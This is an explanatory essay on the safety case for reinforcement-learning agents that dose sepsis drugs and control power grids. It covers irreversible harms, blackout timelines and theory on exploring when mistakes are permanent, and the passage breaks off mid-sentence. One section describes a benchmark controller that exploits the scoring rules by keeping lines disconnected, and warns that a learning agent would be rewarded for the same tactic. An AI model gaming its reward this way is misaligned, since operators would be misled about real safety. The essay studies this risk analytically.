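# Reinforcement Learning for Treatment Decisions and Critical Infrastructure: The Safety Case

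## How a learning agent doses a drug or runs a power grid

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions from the numerical scores that those decisions receive. Researchers call the program the agent, the score the reward, and whatever the agent acts on (a patient, an electricity network) the environment. The method suits problems in which each decision changes the circumstances of the next and results are delayed. Doctors adjusting drugs over several days and engineers keeping a power grid within its limits both face such problems. Researchers have trained agents for both jobs and for controlling cooling systems and process plants.

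Some mistakes in dosing drugs or running a power grid are permanent. A wrong dose can kill a patient, and one overloaded line can start a blackout. A 2022 European Union directive lists energy and health among eleven sectors of critical infrastructure. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) uses that term for the assets and systems essential to society's vital functions.

### Choosing doses in sepsis

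Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by severe infection. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, it affected about 250,000 people a year in the United Kingdom and killed 48,000 of them, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, a registry entry for a planned bedside study. Doctors treat the infection and also support the patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Guidelines cover the average patient, but the right amounts for a particular patient are very uncertain. Excess fluid can collect in the tissues and damage organs.

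Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, describe a typical agent for advising on sepsis treatment. They divide each patient's record into equal time steps. At each step, the agent receives 38 numbers, of which 33 change over time, such as vital signs and laboratory results, and 5 are background facts. One step's numbers don't show how the patient's condition developed, so a neural network condenses the history so far into a summary called the state.

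At each step, the agent chooses a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor. Sun and Tang allow five levels of each, which makes 25 combinations. When a step lasts four hours, the fluid levels are none, under 500 mL, 500 to 1,000 mL, 1,000 to 2,000 mL, and anything above that. The agent does not choose antibiotics or any other treatment. The reward is 100 points at the end of the record if the patient survived, and zero at every other step.

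Nearly all earlier studies used four-hour steps, following the AI Clinician, a sepsis adviser published in 2018. Four hours is coarse, because blood pressure can collapse and recover within one step. Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on past records. Policies with one-hour and two-hour steps had the best and most stable estimated performance overall, though the ranking depended on the learning setup.

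### Rerouting power around an overloaded line

A grid operator cannot send power from a particular generator to a particular town. Current spreads across the lines according to physical laws, and when a line goes out of service, its load moves onto the others. Each line has a thermal limit, above which it overheats and sags towards the ground. A line's loading is its flow divided by that limit, and a loading above 1 is an overload.

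van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard research version of the job. It runs on Grid2Op, a simulator from the French transmission operator RTE, in steps of five minutes. The state comprises the grid's layout, the flow on every line, and how much each generator produces and each load consumes. The agent can connect or disconnect a line, change the output of generators, or use storage where there is any. It can also split a substation. Lines, generators and loads meet there on metal bars called busbars, and moving some of them to a second busbar turns one junction into two, which pushes current onto other routes. Such switching costs almost nothing, whereas paying generators to change their output is expensive.

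If a line stays overloaded too long, the simulator disconnects it. The episode ends in failure if part of the network splits off or a load or generator loses its connection. Real operators typically follow a stricter standard, the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay secure after losing any single component.

Even small power networks offer many possible actions. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, count 405 switching actions on a test grid with 14 substations, or 203 after they remove mirror-image duplicates. A 36-substation version has about 65,000. They also tried six rewards, some combining several objectives, and the agent did best with a simple one based only on whether the grid survives.

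### Policy, return and value

A policy is the rule that maps a state to an action, or to a probability for each action. Training is a search for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the whole sequence, and the quantity it maximises is the expected discounted return. Written out term by term, that is

$$V_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,s}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots+\gamma^T r_T\right]$$

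Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi,s}$ is the average over everything that might happen if the agent starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The result, $V_\pi(s)$, is the value of the state under that policy.

This example works through the arithmetic for an invented patient, using Sun and Tang's reward, their training discount of 0.99 and four-hour steps. Vasopressor doses are in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute.

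| Step | Condition | Fluids | Vasopressor | Reward | Weight $\gamma^t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Blood pressure very low | 500–1,000 mL | None | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Still low | 500–1,000 mL | Under 0.08 | 0 | 0.990 |
| 2 | Rising | Under 500 mL | Under 0.08 | 0 | 0.980 |
| 3 | Stable | Under 500 mL | None | 0 | 0.970 |
| 4 | Leaves intensive care alive | None | None | 100 | 0.961 |

Only the last row contributes, so the return is 100 × 0.99⁴, or 96.1. If the patient had died, the return would have been 0. If four in five patients who start in this state survive on the same timetable and the rest die, the value of the state is 0.8 × 96.1, or about 76.8.

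Because of the discount, a patient who survives after twenty steps earns 82.6 points, fewer than one who survives after five, although survival is surely worth the same to both. When Sun and Tang evaluate finished policies, they avoid this by setting $\gamma$ to 1, which makes a policy's value 100 times the chance of survival.

Interpreting published results also requires knowing the reward scale. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) used rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death, with a discount of 0.95 per step. With 21% mortality and an average of 13 steps, the doctors' policy scored about 30. A policy under which nobody died would score only about 51 at that length of stay. One of their statistical models estimated a learned policy's score at 70, which they took as a sign that the model was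 too optimistic.

A reward that arrives only at the end still has to teach the agent something about the first dose. Many algorithms manage this by keeping an estimate of each state's value and correcting it after every step:

$$V(s_t)\leftarrow V(s_t)+\alpha\left[r_{t+1}+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. Suppose the current estimate is 70, the next state's estimate is 80, discounted to 79.2, there is no reward in between, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The new estimate is 70 + 0.1 × (79.2 − 70), or 70.9. Over many passes, the final 100 points come to affect the estimates for the earliest decisions. The same procedure can estimate the value of each action in each state, and the agent then picks the action with the highest estimate.

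### Where the experience comes from

The sepsis adviser learns offline, from stored records rather than by treating patients. Sun and Tang used a public database of intensive care stays. Their algorithm estimates how likely clinicians were to choose each action in each state, then rules out actions whose estimated probability falls below a threshold, because the records contain little evidence about their effects.

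Grid researchers mostly train agents in a simulator, where blackouts are harmless. The best agent of Zetto and colleagues needed about 40 million training steps, which would take about 380 years on a real network at five minutes per step.

An agent that learns online keeps updating its policy while it acts on real patients or equipment. A frozen policy does not change after deployment, so anyone who must vouch for the system knows that the policy running is the one that passed the tests. With online learning, the policy may be different a month later. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, ties the choice to reversibility, suggesting that cautious online learning can be reasonable for a low-cost phone message, while a drug or device action may need prior evidence and close oversight.

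### From advice to closed-loop control

How much harm a bad action can do depends on who or what can stop it. When the agent is only an adviser, it proposes an action and a person decides whether to take it. Sharma and Pursiainen call this human-in-the-loop and recommend it for high-consequence decisions, such as restoring service and reconfiguring infrastructure. Under supervised action, which they call human-on-the-loop, the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can override it. In closed-loop control without supervision, the agent's output goes straight to the pump or circuit breaker, the next measurement returns to the agent, and no person is routinely involved. They consider this appropriate where people are physically too slow, as in balancing load within milliseconds, provided the design includes safeguards. For crises they add human-in-command, in which people set the goals,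 the safety limits and the points at which the system must escalate to them.

A doctor who receives a suggested dose every four hours has time to think about it, but a control-room operator who received a new switching proposal every five minutes would have far less, and might find it hard to tell a clever reconfiguration from a dangerous one. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) therefore treats making recommendations that operators can audit as a separate challenge from getting good benchmark results. Because clinicians may accept, modify, delay or ignore a recommendation, Zhao argues for evaluating the joint policy of person and machine.

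### Why a learned policy needs its own kind of scrutiny

A treatment protocol consists of rules that people wrote, and a classical controller computes its output from an equation that an engineer chose and can analyse. For a learning agent, people choose the reward and the data, and training produces the rule for selecting actions.

An agent has to explore, trying unusual actions to discover whether they beat the usual ones, and in a hospital some of those trials would hurt people. Offline learning removes the trials, but it relies on records of other decision makers, who had their own reasons for what they did. For example, the sepsis policies that Gottesman and colleagues learned from such records tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. In the records, these patients had almost always received aggressive treatment and had often died anyway, and there were hardly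 any untreated patients to compare them with. The algorithm therefore rated the nearly untried option above the one with known poor results.

The reward is also a proxy for what people want. Zhao notes that a reward for short hospital stays can encourage premature discharge. The sepsis environment in *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its reward on a smooth surrogate for the severity of organ failure, which is convenient for training but is not the same as survival.

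A grid benchmark shows this gap clearly, even though the controller involved does no learning. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to a competition in which a simulated opponent disconnects power lines. The opponent cancels an attack in any region where one of the attackable lines is already out of service, so the controller deliberately keeps selected lines disconnected. The paper is open about this tactic, which is sensible within the benchmark but would not prevent a storm from damaging lines. A learning agent trained to maximise the same score would be rewarded for using the same tactic, and its designers might not notice.

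Rare events make all of this harder. Zhao points out that millions of records can contain almost no evidence about a rare action in a rare state. In *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis*, Ergür, Lindberg and Miller (2026) name "rare but critical contingencies" among the obstacles to practical use on grids.

### Hazard, distribution shift and safety case

In safety engineering, a hazard is a state or action that can lead to harm. Examples include a power line loaded above its limit and a recommendation to withhold vasopressors from a patient in shock. Neither has caused harm yet, so there is still a chance to intervene.

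Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions an agent trained on and those it meets in use. A new hospital, a change in staffing or many new wind farms can cause it, and so can the agent itself. Zhao observes that a policy that treats patients differently from the doctors in the records will bring about states those records barely cover. The further the policy departs from past practice, the more of it is untested. Freezing the policy doesn't prevent distribution shift, because conditions keep changing.

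A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It breaks a main claim into smaller ones, such as that the agent never recommends a dose above a certain limit or that staff notice when its data feed fails, and attaches evidence to each. A safety case for showing suggested doses to a senior doctor in one unit does not cover connecting the same policy to an infusion pump or moving it to another hospital. Researchers have begun to apply this approach to learning agents. The University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician* reports work that mapped AMLAS, a method for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems, onto the AI Clinician.

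### How far each field has come

In medicine, reinforcement learning is studied far more than it is used. *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare* (Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 46 studies from 2014 to 2024 and found a sharp rise in research after 2020, but Zhao judges most reported progress "far from routine intervention". Most treatment studies use only past records. Studies of phone-based coaching more often randomise people, but they tend to measure a short-term response such as activity. *The Helicobacter pylori AI-clinician harnesses artificial intelligence* describes a system that advises on treating *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach infection, and stresses that nobody should yet use the system directly to make decisions for new patients.

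The AI Clinician has gone somewhat further. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes how its developers at Imperial College London first ran it in "shadow mode", a passive evaluation in which off-duty doctors reviewed its output on batches of pseudonymised patient data. The next study would put it on bedside computers in four intensive care units, with 64 participants, to see whether a large randomised trial is feasible. In 2026 ClinicalTrials.Veeva still listed that study as not yet enrolling.

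Grid agents score better than dosing agents but are about as far from real use. Zetto and colleagues' best agent kept a simulated 14-substation network running for an average of 98.43% of a four-week period, compared with 10.5% when no action was taken, but real transmission networks have thousands of nodes. On a 118-node grid, Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller completed 189 of 208 test scenarios without any learned rule, so it is not clear that the problem needs learning. Control rooms have begun to use a different kind of AI. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) identifies GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool that a transmission operator has deployed in its control room. The tool uses mathematical optimisation to find options and presents the evidence for and against each to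 operators, who choose between them.

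## Accident and clinical records: which harms can be undone

Learning agents have treated too few patients and run too few power grids to have an accident record of their own. Hospitals and grid operators have long records of what goes wrong without such agents. These records are relevant to any controller, human or software, because they show how fast a harm develops and whether anyone reversed it.

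### Sorting harms by what it takes to reverse them

A harm is recoverable if the patient or system can return to its earlier condition, even if that takes time and resources. It is irrecoverable if no later action can reverse it. A nurse can correct some recoverable harms in minutes, while others take a utility a year to repair, so the speed and cost of recovery also matter. The table below grades some harms from both fields, including load shedding, in which operators deliberately disconnect some customers to protect the rest of the grid. The times are approximate, and those for patients assume that staff notice the problem and treat it.

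| Harm | Can anyone reverse it? | How fast? | At what cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief low blood sugar | Yes | Minutes | A dose of glucose |
| Brief low blood pressure | Usually | Minutes | A change of drug dose |
| Excess fluid in the tissues | Usually | Hours to days | Diuretic drugs or dialysis |
| Kidney failure | Sometimes | Weeks to months | Dialysis, for life if the kidneys do not recover |
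| Severe brain injury; death of a finger or part of the bowel | No | – | Disability, amputation or surgery |
| Death of a patient | No | – | – |
| Planned load shedding | Yes | Minutes to hours, if the outages rotate | Lost supply for some customers |
| Cascading blackout | Yes, for the grid | Hours to days | Up to billions of dollars |
| Destroyed large transformer | Only by replacement | Often a year or more | Millions of dollars, and a weaker grid in the meantime |
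| Death during an outage | No | – | – |

A reversible harm can become permanent if it lasts. Glucose quickly corrects a brief episode of low blood sugar, but severe low blood sugar that continues for hours can permanently injure the brain. Similarly, the kidneys and bowel tolerate a short period of poor blood flow from low blood pressure, but their tissue begins to die if it continues.

Treatment can also replace one harm with another. Vasopressors raise blood pressure but can deprive the fingers or bowel of blood. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) reports poor blood flow to the fingers or toes in 7.7% of 155 adults, or about 12 patients, treated at one hospital for septic shock (sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure). A finger or toe can recover if blood flow returns in time, so at most 7.7% lost one to this cause, and the share may be much lower.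 In the same study, 23.9% developed new atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that often responds to treatment.

de Nadal also combined these two complications with poor blood flow to the bowel in a single measure of adverse events, which affected 32.3% of patients. That is a normal way to summarise a clinical study, but it would make a bad reward. An agent trained to minimise the combined figure would count a passing arrhythmia and a dead length of bowel as equally bad. Sun and Tang's survival-only reward has a related gap, since a patient who survives without fingers or working kidneys earns the full 100 points.

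### Norepinephrine wears off in minutes, fluid in hours

How easily a clinician can withdraw a wrong dose depends largely on the drug's half-life, the time in which its concentration in the body falls by half. For norepinephrine, a commonly used vasopressor, the half-life is seconds or minutes, while for intravenous fluids it is hours, according to Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. If the half-life is $h$, the fraction of a dose that remains after time $t$ is

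$$f(t)=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t/h}$$

Suppose the half-life $h$ is 2.5 minutes for norepinephrine and four hours for fluid. Ten minutes after a nurse stops both, four half-lives of norepinephrine have passed and about 6% of it remains, but 97% of the fluid is still in the body. The fluid takes 16 hours to fall to about 6%. Turning down the pump is therefore enough to correct an excess of norepinephrine, but staff must wait for excess fluid to clear or actively remove it.

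The short half-life also means that mistakes take effect just as quickly. A sudden drop in the dose can cause acute low blood pressure, and a sudden rise can cause high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat. Jia and colleagues therefore concentrate on vasopressors and train their policy to avoid abrupt dose changes. They consider fluid doses less sensitive because changes take much longer to have an effect. Errors in fluid doses do hurt the patient more slowly, but they may also be slow to undo. Clearing a drug from the body also doesn't repair the damage it has already done, so stopping norepinephrine won't restore a finger that has died from lack of blood.

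### Three blackouts

Official investigators have reconstructed three large grid emergencies in detail, in places to the second. The causes were trees, broken alarm software and poor preparation in Ohio in 2003; frozen equipment and lack of fuel in Texas in 2021; and poor voltage control in Spain in 2025. None was a failure of a learning agent, so the records can't show how often an agent would make such a mistake, but they do show how much time people would have to correct it.

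The 2003 blackout began in northern Ohio, on the network of the utility FirstEnergy. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the alarm system in FirstEnergy's control room failed shortly after 14:14. At 15:05 a major transmission line went out of service after touching an overgrown tree, without the operators knowing. Two more major lines had gone out by 15:41. FirstEnergy and its neighbours did not begin to realise that the system was in danger until about 15:46. At 16:05:57 the badly overloaded Sammis-Star line failed, and after that, shedding load could not have stopped the cascade. By 16:13 more than 500 generating units had shut down, and the blackout covered an area with about 50 million people. Some parts of the United States waited four days for power, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than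 a week. Estimates of the cost in the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

In much of that cascade, relays disconnected one piece of equipment after another before it could suffer physical damage. A relay disconnects a line or generator when its readings leave a set range. This helped in one respect, since crews can re-energise an intact transformer in hours, whereas manufacturers build the largest replacements to order. But relays act on local readings, and many in 2003 treated overloaded lines as if they had short circuits and disconnected them, which spread the blackout.

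In February 2021, Texas came close to losing its whole grid. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas*, a joint investigation by the federal energy regulator and NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, describes generators failing early on 15 February faster than operators could reduce demand. When demand exceeds supply, the frequency of the alternating current falls. If the frequency had stayed below a set limit for nine minutes, relays would have disconnected about 17,000 MW of generation, which could have blacked out the entire Texas system. Operators cut power to more customers, and the frequency rose back above the limit after a little over four minutes.

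The operators had avoided a total blackout but had to keep shedding load for nearly three days, with a peak of 20,000 MW. Planned outages are supposed to rotate so that no one is without power for long. These outages were so large that utilities ran short of circuits to rotate, since they had to spare critical users such as hospitals and keep other circuits for automatic load shedding. Some people had no power for four days in freezing weather. NERC also found that the outages cut power to gas facilities that no one had registered as critical, which reduced the fuel supply to power stations. This made the shortage worse, though nobody knows by how much.

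On 28 April 2025 the grid of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed because its voltage was too high, the first European blackout of this kind. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, puts the first major loss of generation at 12:32:57. Within 24 seconds, by 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. Automatic load shedding started but could not stop the collapse. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that engineers had designed this defence mainly for shortages of generation, which lower the frequency. Disconnecting customers does not cure excess voltage and can raise it further, because lightly loaded lines push the voltage up. Load shedding, which had saved the Texas grid, was therefore little use in Spain.

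Restarting the grid took most of a day. Several attempts to restart parts of Spain from their own power stations failed, and neighbouring areas had to supply the first power. Portugal's grid was fully back at 00:22 and Spain's transmission system at about 04:00. By 07:00, the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had restored 99.95% of demand (Red Eléctrica, 2025).

### Detection against deterioration

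For any of these harms, what matters is whether someone can detect and correct the error before the damage becomes permanent. In symbols, the condition is

$$t_{\text{detect}}+t_{\text{correct}}<t_{\text{permanent}}$$

Here $t_{\text{detect}}$ is the time from the error until a person or device recognises the problem, and $t_{\text{correct}}$ is the further time needed to decide, act and wait for the action to work. The deadline, $t_{\text{permanent}}$, is the time from the error to the last moment when a correction can succeed. It can pass well before the harm is visible, because a patient or grid may already be in a dead end, a state from which every course of action leads to an irrecoverable outcome.

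In a hypothetical case, a nurse follows an agent's mistaken advice to stop norepinephrine in a patient who depends on it, and lasting organ damage would begin 30 minutes later. With a continuous blood pressure monitor, an alarm might sound after 5 minutes. The nurse takes 3 minutes to restart the drug, which takes another 5 to work, so the total is 13 minutes, with 17 to spare. If nobody is watching the monitor and the error is found only when the agent next assesses the patient, four hours later, the total is 248 minutes, more than eight times the limit. The drug is equally easy to restart in both cases, but its short half-life helps only if someone is checking the patient at a similar pace.

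In the 2003 blackout, the first key line failed at 15:05, and operators took about 41 minutes, until 15:46, to detect the danger. The Sammis-Star line failed 61 minutes after the first. In simulations, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron would have reduced the loading on Sammis-Star from 120% of its rating to 101%, and concluded that doing so before the line failed could have prevented the blackout. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme for this and did not try to do it manually. The task force also warns that 15:46 may already have been too late. The deadline for preventing the blackout therefore fell between 41 and 61 minutes after the first failure, which left operators between zero and 20 minutes to act. If a working alarm had made the danger clear at 15:10, they would have had between 36 and 56 minutes.

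FirstEnergy's operators failed with about an hour available. Operators in Texas had only nine minutes, but they succeeded because they were watching the frequency fall and had a procedure for shedding load. In Spain, operators had 24 seconds, which is too little time for any control room to respond. They had shunt reactors, which can lower the voltage, but only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and connecting the rest manually took too long. A person supervising a learning agent couldn't respond to a failure that fast either, so the protection must be automatic or already in place.

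Relying more on software may also slow correction, even if it speeds up detection. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI to displace human labour in critical infrastructure over time and leave fewer opportunities for people "to intervene in real time or reverse course". If a control room no longer has staff who can run the grid by hand, switching off a faulty agent won't be enough to correct the problem.

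### Harm that builds up unseen

Some errors give no signal until late. Fluid is an example, because each dose adds to whatever remains of the earlier ones. Suppose a policy recommends 500 mL too much every four hours, and that the patient's kidneys are working poorly, so the half-life of the excess is eight hours. About 71% of it is left when the next dose arrives. Just after the sixth dose, 20 hours after the first, the excess is

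$$500\times\left(1+0.71+0.71^2+\dots+0.71^5\right)\approx 1{,}500\text{ mL}$$

No single dose looks alarming, yet the patient is carrying a litre and a half too much fluid. An equivalent error with norepinephrine would not build up, because almost none of the drug would remain after four hours. Tests can also lag behind an injury. Creatinine, the usual blood marker of kidney function, may take a day or more to rise after the kidneys are hurt.

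Grids can also lose their safety margin without anyone noticing. After the first Ohio line failed in 2003, the loadings on the key high-voltage lines were still within normal limits. But the grid no longer met the N-1 rule, because certain further failures would have caused dangerous overloads. FirstEnergy would have had to simulate the loss of each remaining component to find this out, and it did not. A grid agent rewarded only for keeping the network running, like the best one that Zetto and colleagues trained, is not penalized for using up this margin until the network fails.

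In Spain, the rules left hardly any margin between the highest voltage operators could allow and the voltage at which some generators could disconnect. According to Power Magazine, the 400-kilovolt network was allowed to reach 435 kilovolts for short periods, but some generators were required to stay connected only up to 435.

### The grid recovers, but some customers do not

Restoring power after a blackout does not undo the deaths it caused. The final official count for the 2021 Texas winter storm was 246 deaths. Insurance Journal (2022) lists 161 from exposure to cold, 25 from existing illnesses that became worse, for instance when dialysis or oxygen treatment stopped, and 19 from carbon monoxide. Another 22 deaths, on hazardous roads, were not due to the loss of power. OK Energy Today's *Texas Winter Storm 2021 Death Toll Reported as 246* (2022) notes that the dates of death run from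 11 February to 4 June, partly because some people injured in the storm died much later. By then the grid had been back to normal for months. The official count may be too low. The Texas Tribune (2022) cites experts who think a complete count may be impossible, and an earlier BuzzFeed estimate that the true number was four or five times the official figure at the time, 151.

People who depend on electrical medical equipment can die long before a grid is restarted. *Spain's 2025 blackout one year on* (Euro Weekly News, 2026) reports that a 77-year-old in Portugal on a mechanical ventilator died during the 2025 blackout after the battery ran out and emergency help was delayed. If a ventilator's battery lasts four hours and the power is off for ten, the grid will be restored too late to save the patient unless someone brings another battery or moves the patient to a place with power.

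The number of deaths caused by the 2025 blackout is uncertain. Officials reported seven in Spain and one in Portugal. To look for indirect deaths, Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, used data from 2010 to 2024 to predict how many people would have died without the blackout. They found about 167 more deaths than expected in Spain on the day of the blackout and the next two days (95% interval 28 to 300), but no clear excess in Portugal. Over the full week, the Spanish estimate fell to 72, with an interval that included zero. One explanation they offer is that some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. Another is that the extra days added statistical noise.

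Spain's mortality monitoring system gave a similar but weaker result. In *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025) estimated 147 excess deaths over the same three days, with an interval from −35 to 330. They say that the system cannot attribute deaths to a cause and that comparable excesses have occurred in other years, but some news coverage has presented the 147 as deaths linked to the blackout. I think the evidence for some indirect deaths in Spain is fairly good and only the number is in serious doubt.

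### One small error in many places

A mistake in a frozen policy is repeated in every hospital or plant that uses a copy, whereas a doctor's bad habit harms only that doctor's patients. The Spanish blackout shows that even a simple rule written by people can cause this problem. Most renewable plants in Spain ran at a fixed power factor, so the amount of reactive power they absorbed, which helped hold the voltage down, was proportional to their output. When their output dropped, they absorbed less, and the voltage rose. This effect hardly matters at a single plant, but on 28 April large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW within a short time. The resulting rise in voltage helped to disconnect other generators, and those disconnections raised the voltage further.

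The remedy was already available. EPRI (2025), an American research institute for the power industry, notes that Spain had for many years required plants to be able to control voltage but had not used that capability. Each plant could follow its instructions correctly while the plants together made the grid less stable, so inspecting them one at a time would not have revealed the danger.

In medicine, an error of this kind could go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose a dosing policy raises patients' mortality from 21%, the rate in the records that Gottesman and colleagues studied, to 21.5%. A hospital that treats 200 such patients a year would then expect 43 deaths instead of 42. The number typically varies by about six from year to year by chance alone, so the hospital would have no reason to suspect anything.

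Pooling data from many hospitals helps detect the harm, but slowly. Among $n$ patients, the policy causes $0.005n$ extra deaths, while the standard deviation due to chance is $\sqrt{n\times0.21\times0.79}$. The extra deaths reach twice the standard deviation, a common threshold for taking a signal seriously, when $n$ is about 26,500. By then the policy would have killed about 130 people. This calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that everyone knows the correct baseline and that the mix of patients never changes. Once the harm was detected, hospitals could withdraw the policy within minutes, which would protect future patients but not reverse the deaths.

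## Mathematical results on learning when some mistakes are permanent

Most mathematical guarantees in reinforcement learning assume that the agent can recover from any mistake. Researchers who drop that assumption have found that the agent cannot rely on trial and error alone and also needs some prior knowledge or someone to ask.

### Returning from any state

The standard model is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions and, for each action in each state, fixed probabilities for the next state and the reward. The agent does not know these probabilities at the start. Theorists measure its progress by regret, which is the reward a reference policy (usually the best one) would have collected minus the reward the agent collected. A typical guarantee is that regret is sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than time. If total regret after $T$ steps is $\sqrt{T}$, for example,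 it is 100 after 10,000 steps and 1,000 after a million, so the average loss per step falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) point out in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that guarantees like this usually depend on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if some policy can get from any state to any other, so that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". An agent can then explore simply by favouring the actions it has tried least. The R-MAX algorithm, for instance, adds the largest possible reward as a bonus to every action whose effects are not yet well known. In intensive care, some doses are rare because doctors think they are dangerous, and this bonus would steer the agent towards them.

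Theorists still rely on ergodic processes, also called communicating processes. For example, *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) uses them to prove a lower bound on the regret of any algorithm.

Without this assumption, learning can be hopeless. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate this with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other leads to a reward of 0 forever. An agent that can find out which is which only by trying has to guess, so on average it loses half of the possible reward, and no algorithm can do better without further assumptions.

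Another common assumption is that the environment resets after each attempt, or episode. This is true of a simulator. In a hospital the next patient may look like a fresh start, but the last patient doesn't get one. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) shows how much learning can cost even with resets. In its example, the agent chooses among $N$ actions in the first state, and a wrong choice ends the episode with no reward. If a full episode is worth $H$, the worst-case expected regret of any algorithm after $T$ episodes is at least

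$$\frac{H}{4}\min\{T,N\}$$

With 25 actions, the number of dose combinations available to the sepsis agent, an agent would lose at least 6.25 episodes on average while learning, or at least six patients if each episode were a patient. The example is extreme because several doses are usually tolerable, but it shows that a reset limits the damage from each mistake without eliminating it.

Moldovan and Abbeel propose that an agent explore only in ways from which it can probably return. They call a policy δ-safe if, when someone recalls the agent at a random time, it can return to its starting state with probability at least δ. Deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Their algorithm therefore enforces a stricter condition that is easier to compute, so it may explore less than it safely could. They tested it on grid worlds and a map of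 Martian terrain.

They also show that even when every situation has a way back to safety, an agent may be unable to use it if it doesn't know which situation it is in. Suppose a patient has one of two conditions, each with its own antidote, and the wrong antidote is fatal. A doctor who can't tell the conditions apart can't rely on either antidote. For the same reason, a δ-safe policy needs a single return plan that works across the possibilities the agent considers likely. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) builds on this work with an algorithm that starts from a set of states known to be safe and cautiously expands that set.

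### Why an agent that keeps exploring ends up in a trap

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied asymptotic optimality, a weaker goal than sublinear regret. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its expected future reward eventually approaches the best available from its current situation. Past errors don't count against it. An agent stuck in a trap where every action is equally useless is therefore optimal, because nothing better is available to it.

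Even this modest goal is dangerous. The theorem covers agents that are asymptotically optimal in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. It also assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", a course of action that brings near-maximal reward forever. Under these conditions, any given event, such as a blackout, will with probability 1 either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning so restricted that it no longer has any real chance of destroying itself.

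The proof starts with an agent that has stopped trying some sequence of actions. There is always a possible environment, identical to the real one so far, in which one more attempt would bring maximal reward forever. An agent that must do well in every possible environment has to allow for this one, so it must keep retrying the sequence indefinitely. If each attempt has a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ of causing destruction, the chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is at most about 0.7%.

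The theorem is a strong argument against asymptotic optimality as a design goal, but it does not predict when, or whether, a particular dosing agent will fail. Practical agents consider far fewer possibilities. An agent with a frozen policy does not explore, so the theorem does not apply to it, but it will never discover that an untried treatment is better. Cohen and colleagues note that AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs all computable environments by their probability, may at some point decide that exploring is no longer worth the risk. They consider this reasonable, given their theorem.

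### Learning where the dead ends are

An agent can spend many steps in a dead end before it fails, which makes it hard to learn which action was responsible. To address this, Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a second value function that tracks only failure and used it to limit how often the agent chooses each action. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, adapted the method to stored patient records.

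The second value function has its own reward: −1 when the patient dies and 0 at every other step, with no discount. Its optimal value for treatment $a$ in state $s$ is $Q_D^*(s,a)$, which lies between −1 and 0. With the sign reversed, it is the lowest achievable probability of death after that treatment:

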